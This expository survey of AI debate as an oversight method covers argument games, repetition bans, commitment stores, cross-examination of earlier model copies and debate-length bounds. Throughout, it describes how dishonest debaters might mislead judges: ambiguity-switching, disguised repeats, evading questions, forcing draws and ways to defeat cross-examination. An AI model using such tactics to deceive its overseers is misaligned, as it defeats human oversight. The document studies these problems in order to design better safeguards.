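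If the ban on repeating an argument applies only to Alice's opponent, Bob, then Alice wins. She answers Bob by citing Carol again, and he can't respond by citing Dave a second time.

Frtús works through the same case, with two arguments for opposite conclusions. His proponent gets one more reply before losing, because his ban does not cover the opening claim. The arguments are the same under both rules and neither player makes a mistake, so the winner depends only on the ban. The results would be the same if Alice defended Dave instead. When the ban covers only the opponent, she can therefore win one debate by defending Carol and another by defending Dave, although the two claims contradict each other.

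### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

These two bans correspond to two standards for accepting an argument. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set contains a reply to every attack on its members. A preferred set is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. An argument meets the credulous standard, also called preferred acceptance, if it belongs to at least one preferred set. Carol's argument forms one preferred set and Dave's forms another, so both arguments meet this standard.

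The sceptical standard, also called grounded acceptance, is stricter. An argument meets it only if it belongs to the grounded set. This set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and grows by adding every argument that its members defend, meaning that they attack all of that argument's attackers, until there is nothing left to add. In the example the grounded set is empty, because Carol's and Dave's arguments are both attacked and each is defended only by itself. Caminada describes the difference between the standards as one between what a reasonable person can accept and what they have to accept.

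An argument game is sound for a standard if the proponent has a winning strategy only for claims that meet the standard. It is complete if the proponent has a winning strategy for every claim that meets the standard. Frtús proves that his game is sound and complete for the sceptical standard when only the proponent is barred from repeating arguments, and for the credulous standard when only the opponent is. Schweimeier and Schroeder prove a similar result for games in which the proponent may not repeat arguments. Their result holds whichever kinds of attack the designer allows each side to use.

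Banning both sides from repeating an argument can give a result that fits neither standard, though a designer might think it fairer. Suppose Alice claims a suspect was at home, and Dave says he saw the suspect in town. As before, Carol and Dave each say the other is unreliable. The table shows what happens when Alice defends the suspect's alibi and when she defends Carol.

| Who may not repeat | "The suspect was at home" | "Carol is reliable" |
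|---|---|---|
| Proponent only | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| Opponent only | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Both | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| Neither | No end | No end |

If neither side can repeat an argument, Alice wins the debate about the suspect, because Bob cites Dave, Alice replies by citing Carol, and Bob can't cite Dave again. But if Alice opens by defending Carol, she has already used her only reply to Dave, so she loses when Bob cites him. She can therefore win the debate about the suspect by relying on Carol, even though she would lose a separate debate about Carol.

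Another option is to allow repetition and count an endless debate as a draw. Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, explain how to find the draws without playing forever. A player with no move loses. A player wins if some move puts the other in a losing position, and loses if every move puts the other in a winning one. Once a program has applied these rules until they settle no more positions, the remaining positions are draws, in which each player can avoid losing by repeating moves. These are exactly the cases that the sceptical standard leaves undecided.

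*The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, by Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, includes draws in its rules. One player tries to show that an argument fails and the other that it succeeds, and if neither can force a win, the argument stays undecided. For the two witnesses, a draw seems more informative than a win for either side. But in training, a losing debater might learn to force a draw by leading a careless opponent into a loop.

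### A cycle of three arguments

Banning only the opponent from repeating arguments can let the proponent win with a case that contradicts itself. Suppose there are three witnesses. Carol says that Dave is unreliable, Dave says that Erin is, and Erin says that Carol is. Alice, the proponent, wants to defend Erin, and only Bob, the opponent, is barred from repeating an argument.

| Turn | Speaker | Argument |
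|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Erin is reliable |
| 2 | Bob | Dave says that Erin is unreliable |
| 3 | Alice | Carol says that Dave is unreliable |
| 4 | Bob | Erin says that Carol is unreliable |
| 5 | Alice | Dave says that Erin is unreliable |
| 6 | Bob | Carol says that Dave is unreliable |
| 7 | Alice | Erin says that Carol is unreliable |

Bob has now cited all three witnesses and has no move left, so Alice wins. But she has also relied on all three, and they can't all be reliable. On turn 5 she used Dave's accusation against Erin, whom she was supposed to be defending. Her claim does not meet the credulous standard either, because to defend Erin she has to discredit Dave, and for that she needs Carol, whom Erin calls unreliable.

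Caminada's game for the credulous standard therefore adds a rule that the opponent wins as soon as either player uses an argument that the other has already used. Under this rule, Bob wins on turn 4 because he has shown that Alice's own witness contradicts her case. The rule would be unnecessary if the ban covered the proponent instead of the opponent, because Alice would lose when she could not cite Erin again on turn 7.

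In Caminada's game, the opponent may also attack any of the proponent's earlier arguments, not just the last one. It can raise every objection in a single debate, so one win by the proponent is enough to show that the claim meets the credulous standard. When the proponent wins, the arguments it used form an admissible set. Conversely, if the claim belongs to an admissible set, the proponent can win using only arguments from that set, because the set has a reply to every objection and the opponent eventually runs out of new ones.

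### The Grounded Discussion Game

Many debates need the stricter standard, because a game that lets contradictory answers both win is of little use to a judge who wants one correct answer. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* proposes a game for this standard, with four kinds of move.

| Move | Player | When the player makes it |
|---|---|---|
| "This has to be the case" | Proponent | To open the game or answer an objection |
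| "This can be the case" | Opponent | To object to a claim |
| Concede | Opponent | After withdrawing every objection to a claim, or if there are none |
| Retract | Opponent | After conceding an argument against its own objection |

The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the main claim. If either player puts forward an argument that either of them has already put forward, the discussion ends and the proponent loses. Conceding or retracting an argument does not count as repeating it. The proponent loses even when the opponent repeats an argument, because the proponent has the burden of proof and must keep the discussion from going round in circles.

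Suppose Alice defends the claim that the suspect was at home. Bob says that Dave can be right, Alice says that Carol has to be right, and Bob says again that Dave can be right. This repetition ends the discussion, and Alice loses.

Now suppose Alice also has camera footage showing that Dave was abroad, and nothing contradicts it. When Bob cites Dave, she cites the footage. Bob concedes the footage, retracts his objection and concedes that the suspect was at home. The debate takes six moves, two for each of the three arguments.

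Alice still has to choose her reply carefully. If she cites Carol instead of the footage, Bob can cite Dave again and win, even though the footage would have proved her claim. Losing one game therefore doesn't show that a claim fails the sceptical standard. Caminada proves that if a claim meets the standard, the proponent can always win by choosing the reply with the shortest defence. Alice should therefore cite the footage, which needs no defence, rather than Carol, whom she could defend only by citing the footage next.

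The Grounded Discussion Game also takes far fewer steps than checking a winning strategy for the simple sceptical game, which involves following every possible line of objection separately. In one family of Caminada's examples, a framework with 44 arguments has 2,048 such lines, but the discussion game settles the claim in 88 moves. Each concession stands for the rest of the discussion, so nobody has to argue the same point twice.

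### Recognizing a repeated argument

A program can easily enforce these bans if every argument has a label. In feature debate, Kovařík and Carey remove each revealed feature from the list of legal moves. The ban usually makes little difference, because the list is endless and a debater can reveal an irrelevant feature instead of repeating an old one. In the example of the five safety tests, Bob wasted all his turns on irrelevant features without repeating any.

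The ban matters more when debaters have no irrelevant facts to reveal instead. Suppose that in the three-switch example, where the light is on, the only legal moves are to reveal switches. Bob speaks first and reveals a switch that is up, which takes the judge's belief that the light is on to 0.82. If Alice, who has the right answer, could repeat this fact, the belief would stay at 0.82. The ban forces her to reveal a second switch, which misleads the judge and lowers the belief to 0.10.

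A ban on repetition is harder to enforce in ordinary language, because a program can block repeated strings but the judge has to catch paraphrases. Language models paraphrase easily, so blocking exact strings will probably not restrict them much. It would work better for quotations, which debaters can't reword. For example, a program could have caught GPT-4's repeated quotations in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. But a debater may also repeat a quotation to make a different argument.

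A debater can also disguise an old argument by adding something irrelevant to it. In Schweimeier and Schroeder's school bus example, the argument for crossing the tracks is that a driver wearing glasses sees no train. Adding that the bus is yellow technically makes this a different argument, so a program that compares whole arguments would allow it.

Schweimeier and Schroeder prevent this with a minimality condition. An argument is minimal if no smaller part of it is an argument for the same conclusion. The version with the yellow bus isn't minimal, because removing the colour leaves the original argument. The debater can use only the original, which the program detects as a repeat. In ordinary language, however, a debater could make the extra detail sound essential, for example by saying that drivers notice a yellow bus more easily. A judge would then have to decide whether the argument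 really depends on it.

A broader rule bans reusing premises, not just whole arguments. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2013) describes a version by Besnard and Hunter, which forbids a reply that uses only premises from earlier in the same line of argument. This stops a debater from rearranging old premises into a new argument, but adding one irrelevant new premise would get around it unless the rules also forbid unnecessary premises. Besnard and Hunter apply the rule to the question of whether the chicken or the egg came first, where it ends the exchange after two arguments. They warn that the dispute itself remains "infinite and unresolved", so a judge who sees only the short exchange could wrongly conclude that the question was settled.

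Language models can help recognize paraphrases by translating ordinary sentences into labelled statements. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for discussions about legal cases and everyday decisions. A language model proposes a formal version of the user's text, and the user can accept or reject it. A conventional program then works out which arguments attack which and applies the sceptical standard. One of the paper's examples is a court case about who owned a baseball, with 77 arguments and 24 attacks.

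The system still has to decide whether a sentence says something new. The language model is instructed to reuse an existing label where possible, and a second check by a model warns the user about redundant rules. But Bowers and colleagues note that if the same sentence is translated twice, one translation may reuse an old statement while the other creates a new one. A repetition ban would block the sentence in the first case and allow it in the second. Their users have no reason to exploit this, but a trained debater might learn which wordings make an old point look new.

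Designers also have to keep the ban on the same debater when the roles change. In Frtús's work, a debate may depend on a claim that another program has to check in a separate debate. If the opponent made that claim, it becomes the proponent in the separate debate and has to defend the claim there. Frtús therefore switches the ban to the other role, so that a debater who may not repeat itself in the main debate may not do so in the separate one either. The same problem could arise in AI debates that narrow to a single objection, since the critic then has to defend that objection.

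Even a perfectly enforced ban doesn't prevent every loop. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) points out that a procedure can also loop while it is still constructing an argument. It may then fail to prove a claim that meets the standard.

### What a ban can cost an honest debater

A ban on repeating a question is reasonable only if the other side has answered it. In Caminada's game for the credulous standard, the opponent uses each move to ask why the proponent rejects a particular objection. The proponent must answer immediately or lose, so the opponent has no good reason to ask again. Free-text debates usually have no rule that forces an immediate answer. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often got away with ignoring questions. Under a strict ban on repetition, the honest debater could not ask those questions again.

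Instead of banning all repetition, a designer could allow a debater to repeat a point until the opponent has answered it. The judge would then have to tell an answer from an evasion, and a dishonest debater could keep complaining that the answer was inadequate. Requiring a direct reply to each question would make it easier to judge whether the opponent had answered, but it would let a debater use up the opponent's turns with trivial questions.

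An honest debater may also need to give the same answer more than once. In one of Caminada's examples, a computer recommends a medicine, a doctor objects that it could have side effects in a diabetic patient, and the computer replies that recent studies found these effects to be minor. If the doctor then says that the same side effects would make the patient stop taking the medicine, the studies are a good answer to this too, and the computer should be able to cite them again. Caminada lets the proponent repeat itself for this reason.

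In an earlier game, the Grounded Persuasion Game, a ban can defeat a claim that deserves to win. The proponent has to explain why each objection fails without relying on a point that is still in dispute. Caminada gives an abstract example, which a debate about whether a dam is safe can illustrate.

- An inspector's report says that nobody should trust the builder's work or tests. The inspector has since withdrawn it.
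- An old survey found cracks. A later test by the builder found none.

Both objections have good answers. If the opponent asks about the report first, the proponent says that the inspector withdrew it, and the opponent drops the objection. The proponent can then win by using the builder's test to answer the survey.

If the opponent asks about the survey first, the proponent cites the builder's test, and the opponent asks why anyone should trust that test. The proponent needs to answer that the inspector's report fails, but the rule blocks this answer because the report is still in dispute. The proponent loses, and no other move would have saved it. The rule exists to prevent circular arguments, but this one isn't circular, since the inspector's withdrawal would have settled the matter. In the Grounded Discussion Game, the proponent can win this claim whichever objection comes first.

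### Whether argument games apply to AI debate

Kovařík and Carey consider argumentation frameworks less relevant to AI debate than other work on persuasion, for two reasons. Much of the research concerns reasoning in which people can retract claims. It also takes the arguments and their structure as given, whereas Kovařík and Carey want to know how arguments relate to the world they describe.

The objection about retraction seems the weaker of the two. AI debates also involve conclusions that later information can overturn. In the vacation debate, the judge switched from Bali to Alaska and back. Some argument games also restrict retraction heavily. In the Grounded Discussion Game, the proponent can't take anything back, and the opponent can withdraw an objection only after conceding an argument against it.

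The objection about structure is harder to answer. Systems like the one Bowers and colleagues built can now extract arguments from ordinary language, so a designer no longer has to write out the framework by hand. But the framework only describes how the arguments relate to each other. Caminada acknowledges that truth "simply does not exist" as a notion in abstract argumentation, and says the theory identifies what someone can defend in a rational discussion.

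Suppose Carol is reliable and Dave is not. The sceptical standard rejects the true claim that Carol is reliable, while the credulous standard accepts it along with the false claim that Dave is reliable. No repetition rule can distinguish the true claim from the false one, because the framework treats the witnesses identically. The judge would need evidence from outside their dispute, such as the camera footage.

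## Holding debaters to what they have said

A debater struggling to defend a claim can drop it, deny having made it or insist that it meant something else. To prevent this, many formal debates keep a record of each debater's commitments, the statements it has to stand by for the rest of the debate. A liar's answer to each new objection then has to be consistent with everything the liar said earlier, which gets harder as the debate goes on.

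### What goes on the record

*Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) summarizes a system that the philosopher Charles Hamblin published in 1970. Two players take turns, and whatever a player asserts or agrees to goes into that player's commitment store. If one player asks "Why A?", the other must assert A again, withdraw it, or offer a statement B and say that B implies A. If a player's store contains both A and its opposite, the other player can demand a choice between them.

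A debater can be committed to a claim without believing it. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of an accused man who defends his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Tracking commitments suits AI debate because a judge can see what a debater said but not what it believes.

Prakken uses the term "effect rules" for the rules that update the store. The last column of the table comes from work by Walton and Krabbe, who distinguish an assertion, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from a concession, which the speaker only allows the other side to use.

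| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Must the speaker defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Adds the statement | Yes |
| Ask why | None | No |
| Concede a statement | Adds the statement | No |
| Retract a statement | Removes the statement | No |
| Give reasons for a statement | Adds the reasons and, in some systems, the statement or the link between them | Yes |

In Prakken's longer version of the conversation about Paul's car, Olga concedes that the car has an airbag, Paul concedes that newspapers reported faulty airbags, and Paul finally retracts his claim that the car is safe. Both commitment stores still contain the airbag and the newspaper reports. Paul's also contains his statement that newspapers are unreliable, while Olga's contains the car's high top speed and her claim that the car is not safe. Under one common rule, Paul loses as soon as he retracts his main claim,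 and would have won if Olga had conceded it.

Some systems also commit a debater to any claim it doesn't dispute. Prakken describes Mackenzie's 1979 system, in which a claim commits both the speaker and the listener, and the listener stays committed until they challenge it. This saves time because nobody has to say "I agree". But in a debate with short turns, a dishonest debater could make ten claims at once and hold its opponent to the ones the opponent had no room to challenge.

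A record also doesn't force anyone to respond. In Walton's example, Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake and cites a witness, Mary. Dana points out that Mary has lied before. Alfred ignores this and asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Mackenzie's rules would allow him to do so, because they require replies only to questions and challenges, and Dana made a plain statement. (The trick fails anyway, since Dana says that Bob has a bill of sale.)

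### Taking a statement back

If debaters can retract freely, recording their statements does little to hold them to what they have said. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, notes that in Hamblin's system both players can keep withdrawing commitments forever. But banning retraction would also be unreasonable, because a debate can end in agreement only if somebody gives up a claim or a doubt, and a debater who discovers a contradiction in its own position has to drop part of it.

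Krabbe's solution is to allow most retractions but attach consequences to them. Suppose Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because John told him that the almanac predicts it. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter drops it and cites weather reports instead. Krabbe's rule removes the whole first argument from Peter's store, including the part about John, because that argument depends on the almanac. Peter keeps his main claim but has to support it with the weather reports alone.

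A debater can take back some concessions freely and others only by giving a reason, while a few are fixed for the whole debate. Walton and Krabbe also describe a mostly lenient debate with strict sections in which debaters can't retract anything. A debater that loses a strict section must either accept the disputed point or give up one of the earlier concessions that its opponent used to win.

In AI debate, the right penalty for retracting a claim is hard to set. If the penalty is small, a debater has little to lose by trying a false claim, but a severe penalty would discourage an honest debater from correcting a mistake.

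### From a dog's ear to a single pixel

Feature debate doesn't need commitments, since each move reveals one true fact that nobody can take back. But Kovařík and Carey think commitments and high-level claims are critical for debate to work in practice. They illustrate this with a version of the cat-or-dog game in which the judge can inspect only one pixel. The table adapts their example.

| Speaker | Statement | What the speaker must now stand by |
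|---|---|---|
| Alice | The picture shows a dog | Everything in it fits a dog |
| Bob | It shows a cat | Everything in it fits a cat |
| Alice | The brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear | The whole ear is brown |
| Bob | The patch is a collar on an otherwise white cat | The cat is white outside the collar |
| Alice | The ear also covers this pixel beside the patch, so it is brown | The pixel is brown |
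| Bob | The pixel is white | The pixel is white |

The judge looks at the pixel and knows who is wrong. If the pixel is brown, Bob can't say that the cat also has a brown spot there, because he has already said that the cat is white outside the collar. If it is white, Alice can't now say that the ear is smaller.

In Kovařík and Carey's account, such an exchange ends when a debater contradicts its own answer, contradicts an earlier commitment or says something specific enough for the judge to check. High-level claims save time because a single statement about an ear covers many pixels. They also help a truthful debater, who will find it easier to stay consistent when describing the real picture.

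Studying this mathematically would require a model of how commitments affect each other. Kovařík and Carey suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked statements in which the probability of each depends on its neighbours. They warn that such networks are difficult to obtain and require a lot of computation, so the approach may help theorists more than people who run debates.

### A claim with two meanings

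A commitment store records a debater's words, but the debater may later reinterpret them. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2019 debates about physics. For example, a dishonest debater might argue as follows.

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore, Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues for Y in two steps: (1) X is true, and (2) X implies Y. X is ambiguous, though. On one reading it is true but does not imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes step 1, the debater says it meant the first reading, and if the opponent disputes step 2, it says it meant the second. The debater never retracts a statement, so the record shows no contradiction.

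In the iceberg argument, X is the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases when its trapped air escapes, and Y is the claim that water then spills out of the tub.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 9 kilograms and the tub is full to the brim. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, which here is 9 litres. At first, 7 litres of ice and 2 litres of trapped air lie below the surface. When the air escapes, water fills the bubble, and the iceberg sinks until 9 litres of ice are below the surface.

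| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 7 litres | 9 litres | Yes | Not by itself |
| The ice and the air inside it | 9 litres | 9 litres | No | Yes |

The ice does displace more water, but only water that the air displaced before, so the water level stays the same. No single meaning of "displace" makes both steps of the argument true.

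The judge can't rule against debaters just for being ambiguous, because the character limit made the honest debater ambiguous too. Asking what the phrase means is enough if it has only two meanings, but Barnes and colleagues found several others. For example, "displacement" could refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and "weight" could either include or ignore the slight lift from the surrounding air. If the debaters can't settle all the meanings within the text the judge has time to read, the phrase will still have at least two, and the dishonest debater can choose between them after seeing the attack.

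### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. It relies on copying a debater as it was earlier in the debate, which is possible with AI systems but not with people.

1. A debater chooses something its opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text. The copy knows nothing about what happened later.
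3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The debater may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use.
5. It can show the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answer it sees.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, and can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the dishonest debater then switches to the other meaning, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's answer.

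The copy must not know what happened later in the debate, so that it answers without knowing which part of the argument will be attacked. If the honest debater attacked first and then asked its present opponent for a definition, the opponent would choose whichever meaning defeated the attack.

A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up compared this to a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it by asking questions. The first player can cheat by switching to a new word that fits the answers so far. But if a partner who has seen only the first player's earlier notes must also name the word, the first player has to choose a word at the start and write it down.

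Mixing answers doesn't help the dishonest debater much. Suppose its copies say "only the ice" 60% of the time and "ice and air" 40% of the time. Ten questions then have a 99.4% chance of producing both answers, so the honest debater will almost certainly have one that contradicts whichever meaning its opponent adopts.

Cross-examination also lets a debater find out in advance which claims its opponent accepts, so that both can treat them as settled. It can make an opponent take a position on a question it has been avoiding. Barnes and colleagues report that the method seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no success rates.

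### Why the formal power rises from PSPACE to NEXP

In complexity theory, ordinary debate can settle questions in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues prove that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger. Like NP, NEXP consists of questions for which every true "yes" has a proof that a program can check, but a NEXP proof may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read.

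Suppose Alice says that a Sudoku with a million rows and a million columns has a solution. A short rule specifies which cells are already filled in. The judge can't read a trillion cells. If the judge asks about a few of them, Alice can invent numbers that fit together, even if the puzzle has no solution.

With cross-examination, Bob can question separate copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate. Each copy hears about only one cell, so the copies will agree only if Alice had a particular grid in mind. If the puzzle has no solution, that grid must break a rule somewhere, perhaps by having the same number twice in one row. Bob asks about those two cells and shows the answers to the judge. If Alice has no fixed grid, Bob can ask about one cell repeatedly until two copies disagree. Either way, the judge reads two short answers. If the puzzle has a solution, Alice can use it for all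 her answers and Bob will find nothing wrong.

Barnes and colleagues make the argument with a long computation in which each intermediate state is too large to show the judge. If the states were small, Alice could state the beginning, middle and end, and Bob could find the error by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. With large states, Alice can give only vague descriptions. After two rounds, a vague middle state may have exponentially many readings that fit the beginning and exponentially many that fit the end, but none that fit both, so Bob can't tell which half to challenge. He can solve this by asking copies of Alice from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. He can then play as if Alice had written out the whole computation.

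The result depends on the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, and that the copies know nothing about later events. Bob must also know how Alice's copies will answer to find the two bad cells among a trillion. Barnes and colleagues justify this last assumption by making the debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows.

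*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which compares debate with other methods for supervising AI, defines a method as reaching a complexity class if the judge has a strategy under which an optimal model always answers correctly. The judge can trust the answer because it knows the model is optimal, but it may be unable to check the answer itself.

Commenters on that post disagreed about how much this applies to real systems. One argued that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems this hard, so a safety argument about optimal play does not cover any machine people will build. Another replied that knowing what happens under optimal play is still useful, just as a proof that a training method would work with unlimited data gives some reason to trust the method. The second commenter added that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas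 people have fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny case of a hard problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication counts as easy.

The practical value of the result is therefore probably in cross-examination, which can hold a debater to an object much larger than the debate while the judge sees only the part in dispute.

### Ways to defeat cross-examination

When asked whether a claim is true, a copy might refuse to commit itself, saying that the question is badly framed and that the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues expect this to backfire, because if the debater later relies on that claim, the honest debater can show the judge the evasive answer. The honest debater can also rephrase the question and, if that fails, present the refusal as evidence of unhelpful behaviour. They still think that if a dishonest strategy defeats cross-examination,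 it will probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

The game may also have no equilibrium. A dishonest debater needs its copies to agree with each other, but its opponent, which is another copy, must be unable to predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they make different moves, and neither team can coordinate in secret.

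If all four players choose at random, teammates make the same move only a third of the time. A team that switches to always playing rock will then win seven games out of nine, because it never loses by making different moves. But its opponents can respond by always playing paper, the first team can then switch to scissors, and so on. Training on a game like this might never settle down, which is a problem for a method whose guarantees are about best play.

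Honest debaters can also contradict themselves. One commenter imagined an opponent asking an obscure, irrelevant question, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two copies of an honest debater might well disagree on the answer. Another commenter described a mathematical argument that uses *x* for 2 and later, after squaring it, for 4, but thought the context would usually make the meaning clear.

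Letting the opponent choose among ten answers makes such slips more dangerous. If an honest debater's copies each misunderstand a question 5% of the time, ten copies will produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, and the opponent can show the judge a wrong answer and leave out the rest. Showing all ten would be fairer but would give the judge more to read.

An honest debater that corrects a mistake faces a similar problem, because its earlier copy will still defend the mistake. Krabbe's rules suggest letting the debater openly retract the claim, along with any argument that depended on it. The judge would then ignore what earlier copies say about that claim. A dishonest debater could also retract a claim, but it would lose the argument it was trying to protect.

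### Stand-ins for human debaters

People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues devised two procedures to create similar incentives in experiments with human debaters.

The first is backtracking. If Bob answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that Alice did not expect, the debate returns to the round in which he made that statement. Bob confirms his answer, and they replay the debate from there, where Alice can choose a different line of attack. Once they complete a debate without backtracking, each has in effect known all of the other's answers in advance. The procedure depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back. In principle, backtracking could take an exponentially long time.

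The second procedure uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a meaning because it was convenient, she can challenge his answer.

1. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes, but only up to the statement in question, and answers the same question.
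2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who wrote which.
3. If Alice's partner correctly identifies the answer from Bob's partner, Alice's team wins.

If Bob is honest, the two answers should look alike. If he has adapted his answer to later events, Alice's partner should be able to tell.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this procedure, and commenters soon found a flaw. Alice's partner can guess correctly half the time even if the answers are equally good. A team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge should therefore challenge immediately and raise its chance to 50%. One commenter concluded that an unfounded challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

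Another proposal is to ask Bob and his partner yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning if their answers differ. But Bob's team could agree to say "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the wording for one of them would expose this, as long as they could not tell which version they had received. Reversing the wording would not help with obscure questions on which honest partners might disagree.

### The lack of trials with language models

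No published experiment appears to have tested this form of cross-examination with language models, although they are easy to copy. A program can run the model again on the debate up to the chosen point, with the question added. If the model reasoned privately before making its statement, the copy would need that reasoning too. Without it, even an honest copy would have to guess what the original meant, and might be wrong.

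Later theoretical work also uses the name "debate with cross-examination" for a protocol in which Bob can challenge the probabilities that Alice reports. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced this protocol in 2024, and Holland and colleagues studied it.

The closest experiment may be Khan and colleagues' interactive debate, in which the judge could question the debaters between rounds. The debaters had already seen the earlier rounds when they answered, so a dishonest one could still choose the meaning that suited it best.

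## Number of rounds and when to stop

A commitment helps the judge only if the debate lasts long enough for someone to break it. Stalling works only on a debater who is about to run out of turns, and the last word matters less once the debaters have stated every important fact. These are reasons for a longer debate, but each extra round takes up the judge's time and gives a dishonest debater another chance to mislead.

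### How many rounds are enough

In feature debate, each debater reveals one feature per round. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 states that *N* rounds are enough if the correct answer depends on at most *N* features. Either debater can use its *N* turns to reveal all of those features, whatever the other does, and the judge then knows the correct answer. The two limits on the judge's final belief, *L* and *H*, therefore both equal the truth, which makes the truth the only best answer.

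If the answer depends on even one more feature, *N* + 1 in total, the debate error can be 1 (the largest possible) in the worst world and 1/2 on average across worlds (Proposition 10).

A variant of the safety-test example shows how the error gets so large. Suppose a machine has passed all *N* + 1 tests, but the judge initially thought it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each one. Alice reveals *N* passes and Bob reveals none. With one test still hidden, the judge's belief that the machine passed everything is 0.001, an error of 0.999. Kovařík and Carey reach an error of exactly 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and asking whether all of them equal 1, because the judge assigns zero probability to the last feature being exactly 1.

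The average error can be 1/2 when each debater has only *N* turns. Suppose *N* + 1 switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of them are up, and the judge thinks each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down. Until the judge has seen every switch, it gives the light a one-half chance of being on. Either debater can keep the judge's estimate at 1/2 by revealing no switches, because the other can reveal at most *N*. The only best answer is therefore 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 whether the light is on or off.

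Most questions worth debating depend on far more facts than a judge can read, so Proposition 9 rarely applies to them. Kovařík and Carey describe two kinds of question for which much shorter debates still work well.

### Independent evidence and early stopping

In the first kind of question, each fact is separate evidence for or against the answer, as is roughly true of the pros and cons of a car. If the judge already knew the answer, learning one fact would not help them predict the others.

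The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If the judge gives a claim the probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. A fact changes the log-odds by

log [P(fact if the claim is true) / P(fact if the claim is false)],

whatever the judge has already heard. The judge's final log-odds are its starting log-odds plus the sum of these changes. Each debater should therefore reveal its strongest facts, and the speaking order makes no difference.

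If both debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can sometimes end the debate early without changing the winner. A debater whose latest fact had strength *s* can add at most *s* in each remaining round. The debate can stop once the losing debater could not move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers, even with a fact of strength *s* in every remaining round.

Suppose Alice says that a painting is genuine (answer 1) and Bob says that it is a forgery (answer 0). The judge starts at the midpoint, a probability of 1/2. The debate has five rounds.

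| Round | Alice's fact | Bob's fact | Odds that the painting is genuine | Most that Bob could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pigments match the artist's (odds × 16) | No sale records before 1950 (odds ÷ 4) | 4 to 1 | Divide by 4 four times, or by 256 |
| 2 | An old photograph shows it in the studio (odds × 8) | The signature is unusual (odds ÷ 2) | 16 to 1 | Divide by 2 three times, or by 8 |

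After the second round, Bob could at best reduce the odds to 2 to 1, so Alice has won and the judge can skip the last three rounds. However, the judge doesn't know what its final belief would have been, because Alice might also have had more evidence.

The rule gives debaters a reason to start with their strongest facts, because a losing debater that saves its best fact may never get to use it. The rule fails if the facts are not independent. With the three switches, one more fact could reverse the judge's opinion even if the last one seemed weak.

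A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the debate error. If the question depends on at most *K* facts, at most *K* − 2*N* of them remain unseen, and none of these can be stronger than both debaters' final facts. Suppose the painting's authenticity depends on 14 facts, the debaters have revealed ten, and neither side's last fact more than doubled or halved the odds. The other four facts could then change the odds by a factor of at most 16. The judge can't get such a limit by swapping the speaking order.

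### Features of bounded importance

The second kind of question depends on many features, perhaps infinitely many, but most matter little. The value of a house might depend mainly on its location, half as much on its size, a quarter as much on its condition, and so on.

Kovařík and Carey also assume that a debater can't reveal a whole feature at once. Each statement gives one binary digit of the feature, starting with the first, and so halves the remaining range of possible values. In the house example, the judge might first learn that the house is in the more expensive half of the city, then that it is in the most expensive quarter.

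Suppose that changing the first feature can change the answer by at most *C*/2, changing the second by at most *C*/4, the third by at most *C*/8, and so on. An honest debater can then reveal digits of features 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on, returning to the important features more often. After *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds, the debate error is at most

*C*(*n* + 2)/2<sup>*n* + 1</sup>.

With *C* equal to 1, this is about 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.06 after 21 and 0.006 after 55. The opponent can't prevent this decrease, because any digit it reveals narrows the possibilities further.

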